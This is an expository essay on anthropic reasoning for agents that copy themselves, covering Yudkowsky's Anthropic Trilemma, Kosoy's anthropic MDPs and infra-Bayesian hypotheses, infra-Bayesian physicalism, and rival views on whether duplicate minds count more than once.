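In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines a person who runs as a computer program and holds a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. The program pauses just before the draw. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of the program, wakes them for ten seconds so they see the win, and then merges them back into one. If the ticket loses, the program wakes up without being copied.

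If every copy counts as much as any other possible future self, winning has a weight of 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000 and losing has a weight of about 1, so this person should be 99.9% sure of seeing a win on waking. Yet the copying happens after the draw and doesn't change the ticket's chance of winning.

### Five responses

Yudkowsky considers five responses, which he calls horns, and is not happy with any of them. (He still calls the problem a trilemma.)

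One option is to accept the result, which means that anyone with enough computing power could steer their own experience towards whatever outcome they liked without anyone else noticing. The copies would need to exist for only ten seconds, and the person who remained after the merger would still have won.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to him that the person should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. But someone who has won at five seconds will certainly still have won at fifteen, and someone who has lost will still have lost. The chance of having won at fifteen seconds is therefore 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999 by the ordinary rules of probability, whereas Bostrom's answer makes it one in a billion.

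A more radical response is that there is no fact about which later person I will be. In that case, I have no more reason to expect to be myself in five seconds than to be Britney Spears. A selfish person could jump off a cliff without fear, because the person who hit the ground would be someone else.

One can also deny that a trillion identical copies have more experience between them than one. In a universe so large that every possible brain forms somewhere by chance, this view makes one accidental brain count as much as any number of ordinary people with the same experience. The view also may not stop the trick, because each copy could look at a slightly different scene and forget the difference before the merger, creating a trillion different experiences of winning for a few seconds.

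The last response starts from quantum mechanics, where each branch has a weight called measure. Splitting a branch divides its measure, and merging branches adds their measures together. A trillion branches have no more total measure than the branch they came from, so the trick would fail. Yudkowsky does not see how a similar rule could apply to programs, since the number of processors running a program can go up or down.

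If we stipulate that a person's weight is divided equally among the copies at every copying, the probabilities depend on the order in which the copies are made. Miller and Turchin, in an essay on whether one can expect to survive a catastrophe by quantum luck, point out that if ten copies are made at once, each has a 1/10 chance of being me. If each copy is instead made from the one before, the tenth has only a 1/1,024 chance. They see the five horns as a dilemma in which one must either accept that people can manipulate probabilities or give up some belief about probability or personal identity.

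### Which question, and asked when?

A smaller lottery, from one reply to Yudkowsky, makes Bostrom's answer less strange. It has a 50% chance of winning and no merger, and a winner wakes once as a single person and later as four copies. At the first awakening, the probability of having won is 50%. At the second, there are four winners for every loser, so someone who knows only that it is the second awakening should be 80% sure of having won. The rule of total probability still holds for people at the second awakening, because 80% of them have won. It seems to fail only when one combines that figure with the 50% from the first awakening, which is a share of a different population.

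That removes the contradiction but not the practical problem. In *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I*, Armstrong (2011) turned the expectations into bets of chocolate bars on a one-in-a-million lottery ticket. His agent regards a hundred copies with the same pleasant experience as no better than one, so before the draw it cares about the average over its future copies. After the draw, everyone who wakes is offered a trade before learning the result: give up one bar now and receive two if they have won. Before the draw, the agent wants its copies to refuse, because the trade loses a bar in all but one case in a million. But a copy that weighs each outcome by the number of copies in it puts the odds at a million to one in favor of having won, so it accepts. The earlier agent would pay to deny its copies the choice, which makes it exploitable.

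The same thing happened with Ellsberg's urn, but here the agent knows every physical probability. One reader blamed the averaging. An agent that added up its copies' bars instead would want the trade accepted from the start, because a trillion winners would gain one bar each. Another reader compared the copies to people with amnesia, who also make choices that their better-informed past selves would regret.

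In the discussion of *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Wei Dai concluded that a decision theory for agents that can copy and merge themselves should not use probabilities of future experiences. Updateless decision theory does not use them, but many of our preferences are about what we expect to experience. If someone is going to torture you in an hour, should you spend the hour making copies of yourself who will escape it? Dai saw no obvious way to translate the wish to avoid torture into preferences that an updateless agent could use.

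### Robots that multiply

Kosoy's model leaves personal identity aside and asks what a typical copy will remember. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a set S of states and a set A of actions, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. In an anthropic MDP, the next step can contain any number of agents, which Kosoy calls robots. With both sets finite, the transition rule is a function

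T: A × S → Δ(ℕ^S),

where an element of ℕ^S says how many robots there are in each state, and Δ means a probability distribution over such lists. For example, a robot might become one robot in s0 and two in s1. Kosoy first had T return a string of states, then dropped the order because it makes no difference.

All the robots follow the same policy, and each remembers every state and action along its own line of descent. The model covers only the first half of Yudkowsky's trick, because T acts on one robot at a time and cannot merge two. It also leaves out memory loss, which Kosoy would handle with a more general model.

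To find the history of a randomly chosen robot at time n, we run the process for n steps under a given policy, pick one of the existing robots uniformly at random, and read its memory. The share of robots that remember an event can differ greatly from how often the event physically happens. Suppose a robot sees a flash on 10% of steps (my figure, not Kosoy's), and each robot that sees one becomes ten robots. Out of 100 robots, ten see the flash and become 100, while the other 90 are not copied. Now 100 of the 190 robots, or 53%, remember a flash.

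### No single distribution fits

Kosoy's first example has only one action, so the robots have nothing to decide. A robot in s0 becomes one robot in s1. A robot in s1 becomes two robots, one in s0 and one in s1. The process starts with a single robot in s0. After one step, its only successor remembers s0s1. After two steps, there are two robots. One remembers s0s1s0 and the other s0s1s1. After three steps, there are three robots, with the memories s0s1s0s1, s0s1s1s0 and s0s1s1s1.

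Steps 4 to 6 in the table continue her example.

| Step | Robots | Share whose history begins s0s1s0 | Share whose history begins s0s1s1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| 5 | 8 | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| 6 | 13 | 5/13 | 8/13 |

In an ordinary environment, the probability of s0s1s0 at step 2 must equal the total probability of all its continuations at step 3, because nothing that happens later can change how likely the first three states were. Here the first probability is 1/2 and the total is 1/3. No single distribution over histories gives both, although the physics is simple and deterministic. A robot could therefore know the physics exactly and still have no ordinary hypothesis that matches what a randomly chosen robot remembers at every step. This is a different problem from the one that led Kosoy to sets of probabilities.

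A commenter suggested including each robot's memories in its state. The states would then be [s0], [s0,s1], [s0,s1,s0] and so on, instead of just s0 and s1. A robot in [s0,s1] would become one in [s0,s1,s0] and one in [s0,s1,s1]. The share of robots whose state begins with s0, s1, s1 is then 1/2 at step 2 and 2/3 at step 3, which is no more paradoxical than any other quantity that changes over time.

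Kosoy answered that the robots in her model already remember their histories, so this only relabels the states. The new process still turns one robot into several, but she uses "Bayesian hypothesis" to mean an ordinary environment for a single agent.

The commenter traced the disagreement to rewards. If the aim is to maximise the total reward of all robots, a planner can treat the whole population as one state and predict it with ordinary probabilities. Kosoy's rewards are "selfish", meaning each robot's utility depends on its own history, and the aim is a high expected utility for a robot picked at random from a late population. The difficulty arises only when a planner has to predict from such a robot's point of view.

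### A stable rule after all

Kosoy at first worried that the apparent probabilities would keep shifting, so the world might always seem too complicated for a robot to have learned. She then found that this does not happen with one action and finitely many states, if every state can eventually lead to every other.

Let E(t | s) be the expected number of robots in state t that one robot in state s produces. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices without negative entries, ensures that there are positive numbers η, unique up to a common factor, and a growth rate λ such that

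λ·η_s = the sum over t of E(t | s)·η_t, for every state s.

The stable subjective probability of moving from s to t is then

P(t | s) = E(t | s)·η_t / (the sum over t′ of E(t′ | s)·η_t′).

In the example, the equations are λ·η₀ = η₁ and λ·η₁ = η₀ + η₁. Setting η₀ = 1 gives λ² = λ + 1, so λ and η₁ are both the golden ratio, about 1.618. From s0, the next state is always s1. From s1, the next state is therefore s1 with probability 1.618/2.618, or about 0.62, and s0 with probability about 0.38. The shares in the table approach these two probabilities.

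The factor η corrects for differences in how many descendants individuals will have. Georgii and Baake, in *Supercritical multitype branching processes*, interpret it as each type's long-term fertility. A robot in s1 will eventually have about 1.618 times as many descendants as one in s0, and they will all remember that it was in s1. For growing populations in continuous time, Georgii and Baake proved that the histories of almost all individuals alive at a late time follow the chain that η defines, with probability 1 if the population survives. Baake, Cordero and colleagues (2025), in *Critical multitype branching*, found similar behaviour for the ancestors in populations that neither grow nor shrink on average, considering only those that survive.

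Their results also show how much a robot's memories can differ from the current population. At a late time, about 38% of Kosoy's robots are in s0, but a typical robot remembers spending only about 28% of its past there, because states that lead to many descendants are overrepresented in memories.

The stable rule describes how a step looks from far in the future. One step after a robot is in s1, half its successors are in s0, so the share of successors that remember s0 as the state after s1 starts at 1/2 and later settles near 0.38. Bostrom's two answers about the lottery differ for the same reason. It would also be consistent to divide a robot's weight equally between its successors, which would give 1/2 at every step. But a typical late robot that believed this would look back, find that s1 had followed s1 about 62% of the time, and conclude that its hypothesis was wrong.

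### When the probability depends on what comes next

With more than one action, no such correction is available in general. Kosoy shows this with two states and three actions.

| Action | A robot in s0 becomes | A robot in s1 becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | two in s0 | one in s1 |
| b | one in s0 | two in s1 |
| c | one in s0 or s1, with probability 1/2 each | one in s0 or s1, with probability 1/2 each |

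Consider robots that alternate between c and a. If 100 of them take action c, about 50 end up in s0 and 50 in s1. Action a then doubles the robots in s0, so 100 robots remember that c led to s0 and 50 remember that it led to s1. The subjective probability of s0 after c is 2/3. If the robots alternate between c and b, the doubling happens in s1 and the probability is 1/3. (These are long-run figures for a growing population in which each robot's result is independent. When a single robot takes c for the first time, all its descendants remember the same result.)

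Physically, c is a fair coin flip in both cases. But an ordinary environment has to assign a probability to s0 as soon as the robot takes c, using only the history so far and that action. The right probability for a typical robot depends on what the robot does afterwards, as if the coin had predicted its next action. The problem is therefore related to Newcomb's problem, although it contains no predictor.

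The effect would show up in the robots' own records. Suppose each robot chooses between a and b by flipping a fair coin after seeing the result of c (a variant not in Kosoy's example). A typical robot will later find that c led to s0 in 2/3 of the rounds in which it then chose a, but in only 1/3 of the rounds in which it chose b. Its choices are correlated with the states, even though it made each choice at random after the state was settled, because robots that chose a after s0 or b after s1 left more descendants.

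Yudkowsky's lottery has the same structure until the copies merge. If a program will copy itself a trillion times after winning, its subjective probability of winning is 99.9%. Otherwise, it is one in a billion.

This can lead a Bayesian robot to a bad policy. Suppose it values each memory of c leading to s0 at 1, and has always followed c with b. It has learned that c leads to s0 a third of the time. If all its hypotheses are ordinary environments in which c behaves the same way each time, it has no reason to think that switching to a would help, even though switching would double the average robot's reward. With more hypotheses, it might switch because of a false belief, such as that taking a makes s0 more likely in the next round. Kosoy thinks Bayesian reinforcement learners most likely cannot learn environments of this kind in general, but she offers no proof.

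## Can an infra-Bayesian agent learn in a world that copies it?

Copying can make a fair coin behave like a predictor, and infra-Bayesianism has a method for handling predictors. In a short online comment on 2 October 2020, Kosoy argued that this method solves the puzzle of *The Anthropic Trilemma*.

### Murphy picks a moment and a robot

Her hypothesis describes what a single robot will experience:

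1. Murphy picks a time n and guesses the policy that all robots follow until then.
2. A simulation runs the copying process for n steps under the guessed policy.
3. The simulation picks a robot at random from the population at time n and reads its history.
4. The agent receives the observations in that history, one after another.
5. If the agent takes a different action from the one in the history, it enters Nirvana. It also enters Nirvana after step n, where the history ends.

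Nirvana gives the highest reward, 1, at every later step. An infinite reward would not work here. Every history eventually ends in Nirvana, so every policy would be infinitely good.

The correct policy is always among Murphy's possible guesses. If Murphy guesses it and picks n, the agent sees exactly what a random robot at time n remembers. In Kosoy's one-action example, no single environment fits both step 2 and step 3, so the hypothesis contains one environment for each step, without specifying which is right. A typical robot's memories therefore fit the hypothesis at any time.

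This also gives a guarantee for the population. Let A_n(π) be the expected utility that a random robot at time n has collected in its n steps if all robots follow π. Let V(π) be the worst-case value of π under the hypothesis. If Murphy picks n and guesses π correctly, the agent gets A_n(π) plus γⁿ, the value of Nirvana from then on. The worst case can't be better than that, so

A_n(π) ≥ V(π) − γⁿ.

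With γ = 0.99, the last term is 0.37 at step 100 and 0.00004 at step 1,000. If the hypothesis is learnable, a sufficiently patient agent with this hypothesis in its prior follows a policy whose V is close to the maximum. The average utility in a late population is then at least about as high as that V.

The construction implies the inequality but not learnability, which Kosoy assumed in the comment. Later in the discussion, she appealed to what was already known about learning in Newcomb-like environments, but she gave no proof for copied agents. She also thought that the maximum of V should equal the highest average utility that any policy can achieve, but left this unverified. If the maximum is much lower, the guarantee is of little use.

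No proof seems to have followed. When asked about the trilemma twelve years after its publication, Wei Dai was not aware of any significant progress on it. Kosoy's later formal work took a different route, the infra-Bayesian physicalism of late 2021, which she explained on AXRP. The first implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent does not involve copying. Its closest test is Newcomb's problem, with $1 in one box and possibly $10 in the other. Aryal and colleagues found that their agent takes one box if the predictor's accuracy parameter is above 0.55. But they told the agent the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and they left multi-step problems to future work.

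### Copying after good luck

The calculations from here on are this report's own, because Kosoy did not apply her hypothesis to the robots with actions a, b and c. In each round, a robot first takes action c, the coin flip. It then chooses either a, which doubles robots in s0, or b, which doubles robots in s1. It earns 1 in each round where c led to s0.

| After s0 | After s1 | Robots that double | Average reward per round |
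| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | a | those in s0 | 2/3 |
| b | b | those in s1 | 1/3 |
| a | b | all | 1/2 |
| b | a | none | 1/2 |

The last column shows what a typical robot in a large, late population remembers. Suppose Murphy has to guess one of these four rules and stick to it. The agent will contradict a wrong guess within a few rounds and, if it is patient, spend almost all of its discounted future in Nirvana. Murphy therefore guesses correctly, and the best of the four rules is to always take *a*, which means the agent copies itself after good outcomes and not after bad ones.

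Robots that use their memories can do even better. Suppose each robot takes action a after s0 only while it has seen s0 in at least 90% of its rounds, and otherwise avoids copying itself. In a large population, the number of robots with that record grows by about 29% per round. These robots and their recent descendants soon outnumber the other robots, so the average robot remembers s0 in about 90% of its rounds.

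This accepts the first horn of the trilemma, on which people can steer what they will experience by copying themselves, but only where many robots have independent luck. Kosoy averages within each possible population and then takes the expectation over populations. If a single program plays an ordinary lottery, either all its copies remember winning or none do, so the expected share of winners stays at one in a billion however many copies a winner makes. Yudkowsky specified a quantum lottery, in which every ticket wins in some branch. On Kosoy's measure, copying raises the expected share of winners in that lottery only if all the branches count as one population.

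### A false guess that comes late

In the comment, Murphy can guess any policy, including one that changes over time, so it does not have to keep to one rule, and this undermines the result.

Suppose all robots always take a, and γ is 0.99 per round. Murphy guesses correctly for the first 500 rounds. From then on, it guesses that the robots with the worst records double in every round and that no others do. In the simulation, the descendants of these robots eventually outnumber all the rest, so the sampled history is almost certainly one of theirs. The agent soon contradicts the guess and enters Nirvana, but everything after round 500 makes up less than 1% of its utility. For a very patient agent, this lowers the value of always taking a from 2/3 to about 0.23, because the expected number of robots with a smaller share of s0 shrinks towards zero.

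In an ordinary repeated game, a late false prediction affects only late rewards, so a patient agent loses little. In a world that copies the agent, a false prediction about late copying changes which robot's early life the agent is likely to see.

A robot that never copies itself gives Murphy only one record to choose from, which is worth 1/2. No policy is worth more to a very patient agent. Suppose we start with the first robot and follow one of its successors at random whenever it splits. The coin is fair along that line of descent, so the line earns 1/2 per round on average, and the unluckiest line can't earn more than this average.

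So the hypothesis, taken literally, makes the agent refuse to copy itself, even though copying could raise the average to 2/3 or more. The inequality still holds, but the equality Kosoy hoped to verify fails in her example.

The simplest repair is to make Nirvana infinitely good after a false guess and keep the reward of 1 after step n. Murphy then avoids any guess that could be proved false, and always taking a is worth 2/3 again. But the learning theory needs bounded rewards. Allowing only guesses that use the same rule in every round would also work in this example, but it may exclude the best policy, which can depend on a robot's whole record. Some version of Kosoy's idea may well be right, but it needs a more careful definition than the one in the comment.

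### Are ways of counting like frames of reference?

So far, every robot has counted equally. Kosoy claimed that her conclusions should hold for any fixed way of weighting the robots. She compared ways of counting minds to frames of reference in physics and said that an agent can be rational under all of them at once. If so, a theory of belief would not have to specify how much a copy counts.

A natural alternative to equal weight is to divide a robot's weight among its successors whenever it splits, as happens with quantum branches. Copying then can't change how likely any outcome looks, so c leads to s0 half the time whatever the robots do next.

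Suppose that copying slightly reduces the reward, so a robot that doubles after s0 earns 0.9 in that round instead of 1, and both successors remember the lower reward. Under equal weight, copying after s0 is worth 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6 per round, while never copying is worth 0.5. Under divided weight, copying is worth 0.45, while never copying is still worth 0.5. The better rule therefore depends on the weighting for any reduction between 0 and 1/4.

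In a long game, one policy can do well on both counts, despite this apparent refutation. Under this policy, all robots copy themselves after s0 for the first 400 rounds. After that, robots that remember s0 in more than 233 of those rounds keep doing so, and the others never copy themselves again.

| Policy, for a very patient agent | Equal weight | Divided weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always copy after s0 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
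| Never copy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Copy for 400 rounds, then follow the record | about 0.60 | about 0.50 |

The last policy works because the two ways of counting make different robots typical. After the 400 rounds, a typical robot remembers about 267 occurrences of s0 under equal weight and about 200 under divided weight. Both standard deviations are about 10, so the two ranges of counts hardly overlap. The robots that continue copying soon make up nearly the whole population, but those that stop hold nearly all the divided weight. Under divided weight, the trial loses 0.05 per round, or about 20 in total, which is little to an agent that cares about the next 100,000 rounds.

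Kosoy seems to have had something like this in mind when she wrote that the average robot's beliefs adapt to the sense of "average" one uses. A robot that is typical under one way of counting sees evidence for the hypothesis that counts that way, and acts on it. The prior presumably has to contain a hypothesis for each way of counting, since the weights determine which history the simulation is likely to pick.

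The reconciliation fails if the robots choose only once. Suppose 100 new robots take c once, and about 50 land in s0. Those 50 have identical memories and no other record that could tell them apart, so a policy has to give them all the same action. Copying themselves yields 0.6 under equal weight and 0.45 under divided weight, while not copying yields 0.5 under both, so neither action is best under both weightings.

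So the example limits the claim without refuting it. An agent can be nearly optimal under both ways of counting if it is patient and the choice recurs, but not if it has to make an important choice before its copies' experiences have diverged. The comparison with physics fails in that case because the two ways of counting imply different choices, while observers in different frames of reference still agree about what happens.

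In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) looks for the correct decision in such problems directly, without assigning probabilities to who one is. He argues that the answer depends on whether the agents are selfish or altruistic towards each other. The single choice supports his emphasis on values. Everyone agrees about the coin, the cost and the number of robots, so learning more about the world would not resolve the remaining disagreement, which is about how much each robot's reward should matter.

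### What the model leaves out

Kosoy called the anthropic MDP a toy model that isolates the main difficulty. Its rewards are selfish, and the goal is a high average, not a high total. Robots seeking the highest total would double after both outcomes whenever copying is free. Starting from one robot, ten rounds of doubling give 1,024 robots, which together remember about 5,120 rewards. Copying only after s0 gives about 58 robots, which together remember about 384. The larger population has a lower average, with 5 rewards per robot instead of about 6.7.

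Kosoy's transition rule allows a robot to have no successors, so an action can raise the average without making any survivor better off. For example, if an action deleted every robot in s1, all the survivors would remember s0 and the average would be perfect. If the whole population dies out, there is no robot to pick, and the comment doesn't assign a utility to that case.

Deletion can also hide a false guess, even if Nirvana is infinitely good. Suppose that in every round a robot is split into one on the left and one on the right, and only the right-hand robot earns 1. The right-hand robot can then continue or delete itself, while the left-hand robot always continues. If all robots continue, the average reward per round is 1/2. But if Murphy guesses that right-hand robots delete themselves, the simulation contains only a robot that has always been on the left. The agent never finds itself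 on the right, so it can't prove the guess wrong, and continuing and deleting are both worth 0. Transparent boxes cause the same problem, and the solution is similar, since a small chance that deletion fails would expose the guess.

Because the model has no memory loss, it also can't represent Yudkowsky's variant in which the copies forget their differences before they merge.

Kosoy sketched a more complete framework with two changes. The first replaces the agent's observations with memory states. If M is the set of memory states, a policy is a function

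π: M → A,

so an agent's action depends on what it remembers now, and it need not fully trust that memory. Erasing a memory moves an agent to a different element of M. Two agents with the same memory take the same action, even if their pasts differ.

The second change adds a larger set S′ of physical states, with a map

p: S′ → ℕ^S.

For each physical state, p lists the state of the world as it appears to each agent in it. For example, if one machine runs the program in front of a red light and another runs it in front of a green light, p returns one "red" and one "green". Kosoy required transitions between physical states to be compatible with transitions between the agents' states, but did not define compatibility, so it is unclear whether the framework covers mergers, where the next state depends on two agents together.

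The sketch also takes the map p as given, although defining p requires deciding which parts of a physical state contain an agent and how many agents they contain.

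## Does the number of copies count if the agent is part of physics?

In late 2021, Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a version of the theory meant to derive the agent's location in the physical world from the agent's beliefs. A physicalist agent starts with a description of the whole world and looks for its own program in it, without counting how many times the program occurs.

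### What it costs to locate an agent

An ordinary hypothesis predicts what one agent will observe. The laws of physics describe fields and particles, so they can't do this alone. An agent that sees through a camera also needs bridge rules, which translate the state of the fields into pixels and the agent's commands into movements. In her AXRP interview, Kosoy points out that physical laws can be short and elegant, while the translation into what a camera records is extremely complicated. She and Appel think this translation probably takes longer to write down than the laws.

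An agent that favours simple hypotheses gives a long one a low starting weight. This can slow learning far more for an agent that learns by acting than for one that only predicts. Solomonoff induction needs only about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes to catch up with a thousand-bit predictor. But an agent that earns a reward only by entering the right password of 20 binary digits needs more than 500,000 guesses on average to find it, even though the password adds just 20 bits to the correct hypothesis.

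Bridge rules also give some absurd hypotheses short descriptions. If someone throws a towel over the camera, every pixel turns black. The hypothesis that the constants of physics change when all pixels are black is only slightly longer than the ordinary hypothesis, because a black image is easy to describe in pixels. Describing the same exception in terms of particles would require a long description of one particular camera.

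In Kosoy's most alarming example, beings in another universe simulate the agent and write its observations somewhere easy to specify. If this shortens the bridge rule by 100 bits, the agent favours the simulation by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, and the simulators can then mislead it about the consequences of an irreversible action. Physicalism removes this advantage but doesn't rule out all such attacks.

### A joint belief about physics and programs

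A physicalist hypothesis covers both physical and computational facts. The set Φ contains the possible physical states, where a state can be the whole history of a universe. Each hypothesis may have its own Φ, so one can describe the world in terms of particles and another in terms of tennis balls. The set Γ contains the "computational universes", each of which assigns an output to every program on a fixed list. If the list has three programs that each output 0 or 1, there are eight computational universes. Even a program that never halts gets an output, which is harmless because the agent will never see evidence about that output.

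The hypothesis Θ is a joint belief about pairs (y, x), with y in Γ and x in Φ, expressed as an ultradistribution, the loss-based counterpart of an infradistribution. If a computer is about to print a program's output, the agent may not know the output or the number that will appear, but it can know that they will match. The agent uses this link between computation and physics to locate itself.

Kosoy and Appel worked out the theory for finite sets and a fixed time horizon. They want the agent's prior to favour simple hypotheses but have not defined such a prior.

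### When does the world run a program?

On Kosoy's definition, the world runs a program to the extent that different outputs would make the physical world different. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp then shows green or red with these probabilities:

| | Green | Red | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If the output is 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| If the output is 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Overlap (the lower of the two) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

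The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output. One mechanism that fits the table runs the program with probability 0.6, showing green for 0 and red for 1, and otherwise ignores the program and shows green three times out of four. No mechanism can ignore the program more often than that, because the lamp must behave the same way for both outputs when the program is ignored, and the two rows share only 0.4 of their probability. The probability that the world does not run the program is therefore at most 0.4.

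It may be lower, because the agent can be certain that the world runs a program but never that it doesn't. A more detailed description of the lamp could reveal that the program was running after all.

The bridge transform extends this idea to any number of programs. It turns Θ into a belief Br(Θ) about triples (y, α, x), where α is the set of computational universes that the physical facts leave open. In the lamp example, α = {0} means that the physical world has settled the output as 0, so it runs the program. If α = {0, 1}, it does not. A contribution θ (a set of weights totalling at most 1) belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

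1. It gives weight only to triples in which y is in α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, the result of the following steps belongs to Θ: replace y by s(y) in each triple, delete the triples in which s(y) is not in α, and then drop α.

In symbols, the second condition is

pr[χ · (s × id)∗θ] ∈ Θ for every s: Γ → Γ,

where (s × id)∗ makes the replacement, χ does the deleting and pr drops α. It means that one can change the outputs freely within α without getting a combination of outputs and physics that the hypothesis excludes.

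For example, suppose the output is 0 and somebody claims that "green, program not run" has a weight of 0.4. Let s change every output to 1. That puts a weight of 0.4 on "output 1, green", but Θ allows at most 0.3 there, so the claim fails. A weight of 0.3 passes. For red, the limit is 0.1, the whole weight of red when the output is 0. The two limits again add up to 0.4. Kosoy and Appel proved that for one program with two outputs, the limit is always the overlap between the two physical distributions.

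With several programs, α can also record partial facts. Suppose a lamp is green exactly when two programs give the same output (this example is not from Kosoy and Appel's work). If the lamp is green, the physical world determines that the outputs agree, but not whether both are 0 or both are 1. Listing the programs that the world runs is therefore only a convenient simplification.

### Why the outputs must be left open

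Kosoy says that if you ask whether the universe is running 2 + 2, the answer is always yes. An agent that is certain that 2 + 2 is 4 has no other output to compare with 4.

Precise probabilities cause nearly the same problem. Suppose the agent gives each output of the lamp program a probability of 1/2. The hypothesis is then a single distribution, with a weight of 0.45 on "output 0, green" and 0.15 on "output 1, green". If the program were not run in some green cases with output 0, condition 2 would let us change the output in those cases to 1. But "output 1, green" already has all the weight it is allowed, so adding more would violate the condition. The world therefore runs the program with certainty in every full probability distribution in Br(Θ), although contributions with total weight below 1 can still leave it unrun. Under Knightian uncertainty, Θ also contains a distribution in which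 the output is always 1, so the condition can still hold after the output is changed.

The agent must also leave open which action it will take. Otherwise, an action could look excellent merely because it was unlikely, as in the cosmic ray example.

Whether the world runs a program thus depends partly on what the agent believes, since any fact the agent is certain of counts as physically settled. Kosoy and Appel tentatively answer that the agent is itself physical, so once it has learned a fact, the physical world contains a record of it. They leave open the problem of proving that different agents would agree on which programs the world runs.

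### The agent looks for its own program

The agent's source code, G, is also a program that takes a history as input and outputs the next action. Programs can obtain their own code by quining, so the agent can ask on which histories the world runs G.

In Kosoy's example, the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It compares what would happen if G, given the input "red room", raised its left hand or its right. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the world runs G on that input, so the agent exists and sees a red room. If the two actions led to the two distributions for the lamp, the hypothesis would assign a probability of at least 0.6 to the agent being in a red room.

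A hypothesis needs no separate bridge rule, because the same code and search work for every hypothesis. It can describe physics without singling out one camera.

To check this method against the ordinary theory, Kosoy and Appel translated causal laws, which come from sets of ordinary environments, into physicalist hypotheses. They proved that the translation preserves a selfish agent's expected loss under every policy. This result does not hold for some laws with predictors. If Omega simulates the agent in counterfactual mugging, the simulation is another place where the world runs G, so a selfish agent may count what happens in it as its own experience.

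### One copy or eighty

Filan asked whether a world with ten copies of the agent should count for more than a world with one. Kosoy answered that the number of copies with the same history doesn't matter and is "not even a well-defined thing". The formalism cannot record this number, because α contains the facts that physics settles but not how often it settles them. If ten reliable machines run G on the same history, a different output from G would change all ten, but a change in one would be enough to show that the world runs G.

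Extra copies can still matter if the machines are unreliable. Suppose a second lamp responds to the program independently of the first, with the same probabilities (this example is also not Kosoy's). The overlap between the distributions over the two lamps is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.28, so the probability that the program is not run is at most 0.28, down from 0.4 with one lamp. The second lamp makes it more certain that the world runs the program at all, but it does not make the program count twice.

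Kosoy's argument against counting starts with two servers in different rooms, both running the same AI. They look like two copies, and presumably still do if someone moves them next to each other. She then considers one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays, and another that has thicker wires. She sees no clear boundary between several copies and one copy with more material in it.

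Vague cases alone don't settle whether the number of copies counts. No sharp boundary separates one cloud from two, yet some skies clearly contain more clouds than others. Kosoy's challenge is to find a rule that handles the clear cases and gives sensible answers in the rest.

### Can separate circuits be counted?

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) proposes such a rule. He imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious mind. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through every component, where no current was crossing, and then moves the two halves apart. Bostrom argues that one mind becomes two when the insulation goes in. Before that, blocking the upper half of a wire would have sent its current through the lower half. Afterwards, the two halves could respond independently to different inputs.

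This rule gives an answer in each of Kosoy's cases. Two separate servers run two minds, however close together they are. A computer that duplicates each basic operation and merges the results after every step runs only one mind, because a single logic gate is too simple to have experiences. A thick wire doesn't add a second mind until someone insulates its halves from each other. For components that work only with a certain probability, Bostrom concludes that the amount of experience can be a fraction, such as 0.85 of a mind, but he gives no formula for it.

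Both theories define their terms using counterfactuals. Bostrom changes the input to one machine and asks whether the other could carry on independently. Kosoy changes the output of the program itself, which changes it in every machine at once, so her counterfactuals don't reveal whether the machines are independent. Bostrom's rule therefore weakens her claim that the number of copies isn't well defined, but it does not show that an agent has to care about that number.

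His ethical argument is meant to show that the number of copies should count. If identical experiences count only once, copying a brain that is in severe pain does no further harm, and in an infinite universe where chance produces every possible brain state somewhere, nobody could ever add to the amount of pain. The objection applies to physicalism, whose loss functions depend on which programs the world runs and what they output. An agent with such a loss function would be indifferent to a second, identical copy of a suffering person.

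Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, disagrees with Bostrom. He imagines that you and your duplicate exchange bits of your bodies until you have exchanged everything. You don't seem to switch places at any step, yet by the end you seem to have done so. Zuboff concludes that the same person has both bodies and both experiences. Bostrom answers that there are two streams of experience throughout, however we count the persons. Kosoy's argument does not depend on who is right about personal identity.

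### Does a heavier brain count for more?

Others want to weigh copies by how much physical material they contain. *We need a theory of anthropic measure binding* (mako yass, 2021) describes two selfish brains that need to prepare for different fates. The first has twice the mass of the second, and the second consists of three synchronised instances wired to one body. You know that you are one of the two brains. The probability that you are the heavy one is 1/4 if you count instances, 2/3 if you weigh by mass, and 1/2 if you count each pattern of computation once.

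mako yass leans towards mass or energy. A thrifty simulator might store identical computations only once, but there is no reason to expect this of basic physical reality. A further objection to counting patterns is that in a very large world, every bizarre experience occurs somewhere. If it counted as much as an ordinary one, we should expect our lives to defy statistics, and they don't. On the other hand, one reader pointed out that weighing by mass makes an efficient brain count for less than an inefficient one with the same experiences.

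When the same reader later sided with Kosoy, mako yass replied that it is coherent to estimate how often one's present experience occurs across all possible universes, giving simpler universes more weight. Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* sets out a similar theory. It gives each pattern of information a weight equal to the probability that a universal computer would print it when fed a random program. A moment of experience has more weight if it is easier to pick out from the world. Extra copies could make this easier. Thicker wires might too, but people who have discussed the theory disagree about that.

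This is a serious rival, because it makes the weight of a copy well defined once one chooses the universal computer. But the instructions for picking out an observer are a kind of bridge rule. The theory uses their length to measure how much an observer counts, whereas Kosoy and Appel regard the same length as added complexity that a good theory should avoid.

### Copies with different histories

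Kosoy does distinguish copies that have seen different things. A hypothesis may predict that the world runs the agent on both "red room" and "green room", and the theory then treats these as two copies.

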